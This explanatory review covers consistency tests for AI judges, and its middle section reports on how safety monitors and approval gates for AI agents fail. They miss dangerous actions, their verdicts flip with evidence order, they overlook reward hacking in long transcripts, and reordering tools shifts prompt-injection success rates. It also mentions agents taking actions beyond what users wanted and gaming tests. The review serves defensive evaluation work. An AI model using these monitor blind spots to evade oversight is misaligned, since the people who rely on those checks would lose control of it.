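*Predictable Compression Failures* also proposes a gate, a rule that decides whether a model should answer or abstain. The user sets a target, such as 95% reliability, and the model judges the item in several orders. The gate then compares two amounts of information, both calculated with a standard measure of how far a probability q is from a reference p:

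KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The amount needed is KL(0.95 ‖ q), where q is the lowest probability of success in any order. The amount available is the average over the orders of KL(r ‖ q), where r is a reference verdict. The model answers if the amount available is at least the amount needed. In the paper's example, 2.0 units are available, so the model answers if the lowest probability is 10%, which requires 1.99 units, but abstains if it is 2%, which requires 3.52.

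The researchers tested the gate on 528 items they had set aside, using six orders and a version of Gemma-2-9B they had trained on similar material. The model abstained on 24.1% of the items. The hallucination rate was between 0.0% and 0.7%, and the gate's decision agreed with the label on 96.2% of items.

The gate in this test used the right answer to decide whether the model should respond, because its reference verdict came from the gold label, the benchmark's own answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the gate can detect errors without an answer key. The paper says that in practice the reference must come from something like a database lookup, a unit test or a well-calibrated checker, and that the method doesn't apply where none exists. But anyone with a reliable lookup for a claim could compare the model's verdict with it directly.

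Even with the low hallucination rate, only 80.5% of the answers the model gave were correct by the standard of the original tasks. The paper measures correctness and hallucination separately and warns that they need not coincide.

With a gold label, the published formula also lets some stable errors through. The amount available becomes the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and this is largest when the model is most wrong. Here is what the formula gives for two orders and a 95% target:

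| Chance given to the right answer in each order | Available | Needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 | Answer |
| 90% and 10% | 1.20 | 1.99 | Abstain |
| 10% and 10% | 2.30 | 1.99 | Answer |

The gate stops the model when its verdict depends on the order, but not when the model is consistently wrong. According to the paper, though, the gate is designed to reject stable but poorly supported answers. Given the 96.2% agreement, either the test contained few cases like the one in the last row or the researchers' code differs from the formula.

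### Averaging over orders

Averaging a factuality judge's results across different orders can make it more accurate without a reference verdict. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (March 2026), using 300 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has four candidate answers, and the judge must find the most factually reliable one. Their method, PCFJudge, shows the judge the candidates in seven orders. Each time, the judge scores every candidate from 0 to 100, ranks them all and notes which ones express appropriate uncertainty. PCFJudge then combines the results, with half the weight on the average score and most of the rest on ranks and how often each candidate came first.

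| Method | Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| Same order repeated | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
| Three orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven orders, run three times | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last row, which took 21 calls per question. A single run of seven orders gained 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 for Claude. Seven calls in the same order gained almost nothing, so the improvement came from changing the order, not just from making more calls. The exact weights mattered little, since counting only how often each candidate came first gave 89.00% and 88.33%.

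With 21 calls, the method corrected 21 of GPT-5.4's 42 original errors and introduced 5 new ones. For Claude, it corrected 17 of 41 and introduced 7, a net gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). At least half of each judge's original errors remained, so most of the remaining errors were not order effects that averaging could remove.

### Evidence in the middle and evidence in conflict

Irrelevant text around the evidence can also make a fact-checker misjudge a claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed all the evidence for each claim together at one of 11 positions in a long prompt and filled the rest with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Five open models judged claims from three datasets, with prompts of four lengths from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

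Accuracy was usually highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end. The table shows results for three models on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia. The last three columns give the lowest accuracy over the four prompt lengths:

| Model | No evidence | Evidence without filler | Evidence at start | In the middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 67% |
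| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

With the evidence in the middle of its longest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B was 52% accurate, worse than with no evidence. That is close to guessing, because the sample had about equal numbers of true and false claims. The larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen3-32B did worst with the evidence at the end, rather than at the start or in the middle, so a developer can't assume that the middle is always worst. Testing the evidence in another position takes only one extra call.

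When two sources disagree, their order can also influence which one the model's answer follows. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questions with both passages of text and short database entries, such as "Colonia Roma, located in, Mexico City". In some versions, they replaced either the text or the database entry with a plausible falsehood. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer on 87% of questions when the sources agreed, 52% when the text was false and 32% when the database entry was false.

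The researchers tested the models with the correct evidence first and with the false evidence first. For GPT-5.1, the order changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the database entry was false, GPT-4o did about 10 points better with the correct evidence first. DeepSeek-V3.2 did nearly 8 points worse with the correct evidence first when the text was false. These are differences in average accuracy, so verdicts that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out.

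A model can show only a small order effect and still be badly misled by false evidence. A false database entry lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 55 points, almost regardless of where the entry appeared. However, some of these questions may have been unfair. If the two sources name different cities, the evidence doesn't show which is right. A careful checker might report the conflict or name both cities, which an exact-match score counts as wrong.

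### Asking the same question again

When a model answers from memory, there is no evidence to reorder, but developers can check whether it gives the same answer when they ask again. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples several more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. If the model invented a detail, the samples will often contain different ones.

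Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose a model is asked ten times where someone was born, and it answers Vienna five times in various wordings, Graz three times and Linz twice. The groups have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives an entropy of about 1.5 bits. If all ten answers are Graz, the entropy is zero, even if the person was born somewhere else.

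Repeated sampling finds errors only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Suppose it gives the same false answer 95% of the time. The chance that five further samples all repeat it is 77%, and for 20 samples it is 36%. If the model gives the false answer 99.9% of the time, the chance that 20 samples all repeat it is 98%, so taking more samples hardly helps.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, tried to improve fact-checking while making fewer model calls. Their method, ConFactCheck, picks out the names, dates and other key facts in an answer and turns each into a separate question. In their example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Asked directly for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022. A second model compares the two replies and flags the mismatch. If the replies match, ConFactCheck then looks at the probabilities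 of the first model's five most likely next words and flags the fact if those probabilities are too evenly spread.

The same study tested SAC³, a method from 2023 that rewords the question and checks whether the answer changes. These are the results for answers by Llama-3.1-8B to three sets of factual questions:

| Method | Calls or samples | Seconds per question | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
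| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 20 | 13.4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| SAC³ | 5 | 15.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ConFactCheck | 3.8 | 9.5 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The last three columns are areas under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and flagging answers at random scores the share of answers that are wrong. The study doesn't report that share for Llama-3.1-8B, but it was between 46% and 69% for three Phi-3 models. If Llama's share was similar, some of the lower scores in the table are hardly better than chance.

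SelfCheckGPT did slightly better than ConFactCheck on two of the three sets, but needed about five times as many calls or samples. Rewording did worst on two of the sets. In principle, rewording a question can catch an answer that depends on a particular phrase, which repeating the same prompt would miss. But it can also accidentally change the question's meaning, so a different answer may be correct.

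ConFactCheck can catch a real error that a benchmark scores as a false alarm. One model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, though construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date. The benchmark checked only the building's name, so it marked the response correct and the flag counted as a false alarm.

None of these methods can find a false belief that the model repeats with confidence. If the model had learned that Argentina won in 2006, it would probably give that year again when asked directly, and assign it a high probability. The direct question and the probability check would then both support the mistake.

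### Asking about the opposite

Another check is to ask the judge about a claim and its negation. Exactly one of "the building opened in 1952" and "the building did not open in 1952" is true, so a judge that accepts both or rejects both has made a mistake. The check takes two calls and one new sentence. A judge that calls every claim true passes any order test because its verdict never changes, but it contradicts itself on every negated pair.

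Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested how well models judge statements and their negations. They used GPT-4o to add a single "not" to statements from existing benchmarks, so that each true statement became false and each false one true. After automatic and manual checks, 1,950 pairs remained. Four small open models judged both versions. With negation, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on question answering and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue.

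Seo and colleagues scored the verdicts against labels, but their figures also give a minimum for how often a judge contradicted itself, which can be checked without labels. The two statements in a pair have different right verdicts, so a judge that is right about one and wrong about the other has given both the same verdict. The share of contradictory pairs is therefore at least the gap between the two accuracy figures. For Llama-3-8B, that is at least 21% of the pairs on question answering and 33% on dialogue.

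A contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong. In this study, the wrong verdict was more often the one on the negated statement, and the models tended to call negated statements hallucinations. Many contradictions may therefore come from misreading "not" and be weak evidence about the original claim. The check also works only if the judge must choose between true and false. If it can answer that the evidence is insufficient, that answer can be correct for both the claim and its negation.

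Negating a claim can't expose a false belief that the model applies consistently. A model that wrongly believes a building opened in 1952 will accept the statement that it did and reject the statement that it didn't. Both verdicts are wrong, but they don't contradict each other.

### Asking other models

Asking other models can help catch a model's misconceptions, since the others may not share them. Finch-Zk, a system described by Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, sends reworded versions of the original prompt to several models. A judge then compares each sentence of the answer under test with each new response, and gives the sentence 0 if the response supports it, 1 if the response contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The sentence's risk score is the weighted average of these numbers.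 With equal weights, a sentence would score 0.7 if three responses contradicted it, one supported it and one did neither.

This takes many calls. With five new responses and a ten-sentence answer, the judge makes 50 comparisons, in addition to the calls needed to generate the responses. An optional setting reduces the number by judging all the sentences in one query.

The researchers tested Finch-Zk on FELM, a set of 847 answers that people had checked for errors. At the level of whole answers:

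| Method | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7% | 53.5% | 62.0 |
| Finch-Zk, one model only | 77.2% | 51.8% | 62.0 |
| Finch-Zk, several models | 83.8% | 53.2% | 65.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score. Adding other models mainly reduced false alarms, while the share of wrong answers that the system found stayed just above half. Using more responses didn't reliably raise F1, which was 64.6 with three responses and 64.5 with twenty.

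Some of the missed errors came from how the judge compared the texts. When it assessed all the sentences in one query, Finch-Zk found 72% of the false sentences instead of 53%, though only 37% of the sentences it flagged were false, instead of 46%. But language models learn from much of the same material, and if every model has picked up the same false claim, every response will support it. The sentence will then get a risk score of 0, the same as a true sentence that every response supports.

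## Safety monitors and approval gates

AI agents now run commands, edit files and call outside services with little supervision, so developers use a second model to judge what they do. This judge can be a monitor, which reads a record of what an agent did and flags misconduct, or an approval gate, which reads a proposed action and the evidence for it, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

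Mistakes by safety monitors and approval gates are hard to count because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for the company's coding agent. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions to test it on, and the gate missed nine of them (17%), which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the gate runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

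OpenAI also has few confirmed dangerous actions to test on. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that its gate approved 99.1% of the real requests it reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine refusals. They measured safety on synthetic cases instead, and the gate refused 90.3% of the actions that went further than the user wanted. An order test can run on ordinary traffic because it doesn't need confirmed dangerous actions.

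### Reordering a gate's evidence

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran such a test in November on 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. Each judge received a structured file containing the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and answered "allow", "ask" or "block". The researchers shuffled the parts of the file without changing their content. As a control, they also sent the file repeatedly in the same order.

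| Judge | Orders tried | Proposals where the decision changed with order | Proposals where it changed on same-order repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 1 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 0 of 98 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 4 of 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 0 of 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 2 of 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 0 of 98 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 0 of 98 |

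Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on only seven orders, so it had fewer chances to change its decision, but that doesn't explain its lead. On the same seven orders, the other judges changed their decisions on 13% to 85% of proposals.

Together, the three most stable judges changed their decisions on 49 proposals, always between "allow" and "block". None of the orders produced an "ask" on those proposals, although that option is meant for close calls. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, 82% to 92% of the changes were between "allow" and "ask", which affects whether a person sees the action but never blocks it outright.

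The proposals weren't labeled with correct decisions, so the study can't show how often any judge was right. But if each proposal has one right decision, a judge's average error rate is at least half the rate at which its verdicts differ between two random orders. That rate was 3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 47% for Qwen3.5-9B, so their average error rates would be at least 1.5% and 23.5%, respectively.

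### Requiring several orders to agree

A gate can also use the order test to make its decisions. Bounite and Iklassov propose showing the judge the evidence in three random orders and acting only if all three decisions agree. Otherwise the gate abstains, and the action goes to a person or is refused. To test the rule, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of orders from their recorded decisions and counted how often the two sets led to contradictory decisions about the same proposal.

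| Judge | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, majority of three | Contradictions, all three must agree | Abstentions, all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 57% |
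| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 2% | 57% |

The drop in contradictions is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. Suppose a gate chose between "allow" and "block" by tossing a coin. Three tosses would agree a quarter of the time, and two sets of three would each be unanimous but give opposite verdicts only 1 time in 32, or about 3%. The gate would therefore rarely contradict itself under this rule, but it would abstain on 75% of proposals, so the abstention rate is more informative.

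A developer can estimate that rate before adopting the rule. If a judge gives only two different decisions on a proposal and three orders don't all agree, the split must be two to one. Two of the three possible pairs then disagree. The abstention rate is therefore one and a half times the rate at which two orders disagree:

abstentions with three orders = 1.5 × disagreements between two orders

This predicts 39% for Gemma, and the measured rate was 38%. Qwen3.5-9B's measured rate was further below its prediction (65% against about 70%), which would happen if the model sometimes gave all three decisions on the same proposal.

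The rule triples the number of calls. For the three most stable judges, a person would have to review 5% to 11% of these proposals, which may be acceptable for consequential actions. The other four would refer so many to a person that the gate would save little work. A majority vote abstains far less often, on 10% of proposals for Qwen3.5-9B and at most 1% for every other judge, but the four less stable judges still give contradictory verdicts on 17% to 28% of proposals.

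Putting the evidence in one fixed order requires only a single call and makes the gate repeatable. But on 2% to 48% of proposals, depending on the judge, the standard order produced a different decision than most random orders did. A fixed order alone doesn't show which proposals are affected.

### Changes that cancel out in the total

Order can also affect the tests that developers use to measure an agent's security. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, which gives an agent 400 tasks, each with an attacker's tool among the legitimate ones, and records whether the attack succeeds. The order of the tools depended on a random seed, a number that Python generates each time it starts. Few people running the benchmark would have known that the order varied.

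With the seed fixed, all seven agents in the study produced identical outcomes on a rerun. With a different seed, Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes changed on up to 17% of tasks, yet its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points. If g attacks start to succeed and l attacks stop succeeding, then

outcomes changed = g + l, but change in the total = g − l

Gemma-3-27B is the clearest case. Between two seeds, 28 of its 400 outcomes changed, 14 in each direction, so the attack success rate stayed at 8.2%. Only 19 of the 33 attacks that succeeded with one seed also succeeded with the other.

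The evidence that tool order was responsible is strong. The researchers made 20,770 comparisons, each of one task under two seeds. The outcome never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where the seeds happened to produce the same tool order. It differed in 1,313 of the others.

Fixing the order would make the results repeatable but could change the overall success rate much more. The benchmark's attacker tools all have capitalised names, which computers usually sort ahead of lower-case ones. When the researchers sorted the list, the attacker's tool came first, and when they reversed it, the tool came last. For Llama-3.1-8B, 84 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 9 only with the reversed one, so the success rate was almost 19 points higher with the sorted list.

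Averaging a defence's effect over many random tool orders is more reliable than measuring it with a single seed. One defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another, too little to distinguish from the effect of the seed. In tests on eight new sets of random tool orders, the rate was lower with the defence in all eight, by 4.8 points on average.

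### Why an order test needs a partner

A gate that blocks every action passes every order test, as does a judge that calls every claim true, because their verdicts never change. To rule out such judges, a tester also needs to make an edit that should change the verdict and check whether it does.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran both kinds of test on guard models, which check a conversation against a list of rules. They shuffled the rules, which shouldn't change the verdict. For conversations that broke a rule, they also deleted that rule, which should change the verdict from unsafe to safe.

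| Guard model | Same verdict after shuffling the rules | Verdict changed to safe after deleting the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 89% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 87% | 36% |

Of the three models, only DynaGuard-8B was built for this job, and it did almost as well as the best one on the order test. But its verdict seldom changed when the relevant rule was removed. Li and colleagues conclude that it relies on its own standard of what is unsafe rather than the rules it is given, and the order test alone would not have shown this.

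Weng and colleagues also pair the two kinds of test for judges of agent safety. In one edit, they moved a policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front, without changing its meaning. This changed 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and none for GPT-5.6-sol, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed on repeat runs with the order left the same. When they instead replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed.

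Nobody knows exactly how many verdicts the lenient policy should change, but conduct that is safe under the strict policy must also be safe under the lenient one. The partner test can therefore check consistency without labels, and the judges had one violation in 1,000 comparisons. In Weng and colleagues' own figures, the change of policy altered at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did for every judge, although they say that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

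The *Judge Reliability Harness* from Dev and colleagues tests AI judges with both harmless and meaningful edits, though it does not reorder anything. The harmless edits change an answer's spacing, indentation, wording or length. The meaningful edit, a label flip, rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict reverses. In March 2026 the researchers tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict on 83% of exact duplicates, 73% to 83% of answers with a changed layout, and only 50% of answers with a label flip.

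That 50% is only 20 correct verdicts out of 40, from four judges on ten items, so it is better treated as a warning than as a precise estimate. The gap also did not appear on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the judges scored 63% on label flips and 50% to 62% on layout changes.

Partner tests can also show whether a judge tends to miss violations or raise false alarms. The harness includes 16 agent transcripts edited to contain a violation and 16 edited to comply with the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and raised one false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and raised four false alarms. Both were 81% accurate, but a developer worried about missed attacks would prefer Gemini. The test took considerable work because people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations before using them.

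An order test will also miss a fault in the surrounding software that keeps evidence from reaching the monitor, because reordering evidence that never arrives can't change the verdict. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 cases in which a safety check kept running although the relevant evidence no longer reached the point of decision. Liao found these faults by planting a known item in the affected part of the input and checking whether the monitor received it, which is in effect a partner test for the whole system.

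### Missed violations and false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of paired cases for monitors. Each of its 1,505 pairs has one solution that involves misbehaviour and one harmless solution to the same task. A monitor that flags every solution gets exactly half of the verdicts right, because it catches all the misbehaviour but raises a false alarm on every harmless solution.

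The 22 monitors, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. A monitor that misses 70% can judge both solutions correctly in at most 30% of the pairs. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation of −0.54), so they differ partly in how readily they flag.

Asking monitors to quote evidence for a flag had a similar effect. They missed fewer open breaches of safety rules, but false alarms rose sharply. The instruction helped little with sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards a hint in the prompt, perhaps because no single passage reveals the misbehaviour.

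After Qwen3-4B was trained as a monitor on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate rose from 49% to 86% on coding tasks where a model games the test instead of solving the problem. A partner test therefore needs to cover the kinds of misconduct the monitor is supposed to catch.

### When judges agree with one another

Comparing several judges is another way to look for mistakes without labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether agreement between four safety judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier) was a sign of accuracy. The judges decided whether chatbots had given harmful answers to requests designed to get past their safeguards, and people had labelled the same answers.

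The researchers scored agreement on each answer from 0 to 1. If p is the share of judges that call the answer harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged the scores over the answers to each harmful request and compared these averages with the judges' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably accompany high accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

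Agreement is probably lower in this sample than it would be in normal use. People labelled only answers that a fifth judge had called harmful, and most were harmless. The sample therefore contains many answers that fool judges, though attacks tend to produce such answers too.

### Monitoring tasks without an order test

No published order test seems to cover monitors that read a full transcript of an agent's work, or the reasoning it wrote along the way. The main obstacle is that the order of events is evidence. Deleting a file after backing it up is different from deleting it first, so a monitor that changes its verdict when someone swaps those steps may be right. Bounite and Iklassov exclude conversation turns from their method for this reason.

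Researchers can vary other features of a transcript. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) changed the length from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted which two.

The approval gates in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no published order test either, though parts of their input may be suitable for one. Anthropic's gate, for example, uses a default list of more than twenty kinds of action to block. If no rule takes priority over another, shuffling the rules should not change any decision, and Anthropic could check this on the 10,000 tool calls it used to count false alarms.

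## Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Given enough money, people could label every tool call a safety gate reviews, but they would still have no way to determine the correct value of most chess positions or the true probability of an event in 2035, or to settle who should get bail. Fluri and colleagues chose these three fields in 2023 because a tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

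### Turning the chessboard

Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires the king and rook to be on their original squares. All other chess moves work the same way in every direction. Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns or castling rights therefore preserves every legal move and checkmate, so best play must lead to the same result.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 suitable positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in rating. They also ran three checks on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Leela's rating should stay the same if White and Black trade places, or after a player makes the only legal move. It should barely change after Leela's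 own recommended move, because the rating already assumes best play.

| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black trade places | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions. In each, at least one rating was wrong by more than 0.25, an eighth of the scale. Randomness can't explain this, because the researchers ran the engine in an almost fully deterministic mode. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White a mating attack. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

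Leela is still far better than any human, so a failed check is evidence against one rating rather than the whole engine. A player facing Leela can't expect to benefit from an error that occurs on one unusual position in a thousand. Someone using Leela to analyse a single position has more reason to worry, but can rotate the board, where the rules allow it, and see whether the rating changes.

### More search, and a search for failures

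Leela rates a position by exploring possible continuations. Fluri and colleagues varied the amount of search in the recommended-move check and found that more search made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. With eight times as much search, differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5% of cases, and those above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. At that rate, each doubling of the search removes roughly a third to a half of the failures.

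Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling. If one board in 10,000 fails, a tester needs about 30,000 random boards for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. The researchers therefore also tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards, selects those whose ratings change most when rotated by 180 degrees, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats the process. Both methods examined 50,000 boards:

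| Method | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Directed search, first run | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |

The directed search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but that figure compares about 45 boards with about five. It also found fewer small differences because it targeted large ones. Random sampling estimates how often a user will meet a failure on boards like those sampled. A directed search shows how bad failures can get, but its failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

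### Whether a failed check is a fault

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that such checks are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish, another leading engine. They traced many of its inconsistencies to the order in which it examines moves. Stockfish skips lines of play that look irrelevant given what it has already examined, so transforming the board changes the order of moves and can change what it skips.

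Martin and colleagues forced the same order on both boards. In searches ten half-moves deep, this removed more than 95% of the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on positions from real games. At 20 half-moves, it fully removed only 5% to 10% of the differences. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, however, every difference disappeared once the search was deep enough.

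Stockfish's maintainers call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because forcing a consistent order would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it doesn't make both ratings right. Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues matched two versions of Stockfish to Leela's playing strength. The version with a neural network changed its rating by more than 0.5 on 1.8% of transformed boards, compared with 0.4% for the version with handwritten rules. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to play equally well.

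General-purpose language models do much worse. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 500 pawnless positions before and after a 180-degree rotation. Depending on the model, the two ratings were within three pawns of each other for only 1.6% to 10.6% of the pairs. The models received the board as a line of text and often misread the rotated version. In 818 answers, they rejected a legal position because they claimed one side had more than one king. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they can do. Even so, failures this common are evidence that the whole system is unreliable, at least as a judge of such positions.

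### Forecasts that have to fit together

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used rules that go beyond giving the same answer to the same question. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record can't be slower for 2040 than for 2035. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

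| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Records and running totals move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A strong negation violation means the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to more than 120% or less than 80%, so at least one is off by more than 10 percentage points. Randomness played a small part. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words, 6% of the questions produced a strong violation, compared with 30.8% when they used four different wordings.

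GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and the researchers suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models get better. But the scoring is also stricter for Bayes' rule. The score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2, while a negation pair has to be off by 0.2.

Reducing one kind of inconsistency didn't reduce the others. When the prompt told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but Bayes violations rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

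### Putting a price on inconsistency

A missing 10 percentage points on one check isn't obviously as bad as a broken product on another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten checks on a common scale by treating forecasts as prices in a betting market. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In their market, a trader who moves an event's probability from p to p′ receives

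ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens, and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

with a negative amount meaning a loss.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The trader moves these probabilities to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first bet and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. The profit is about one cent either way, and the researchers count any violation worth at least that much as a failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they would cost the forecaster nearly six cents, because errors near 0% and 100% cost more in this market.

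By this standard OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks built from prediction-market questions.

### Consistency and accuracy

The same study tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate ones. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The table shows how strongly the guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

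| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so all ten checks together were only a slightly better guide to forecasting ability than a general exam. The check in the first row was a much better guide. Picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results exaggerates its value, although this one did well on both sets of questions. It is also harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails this one, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

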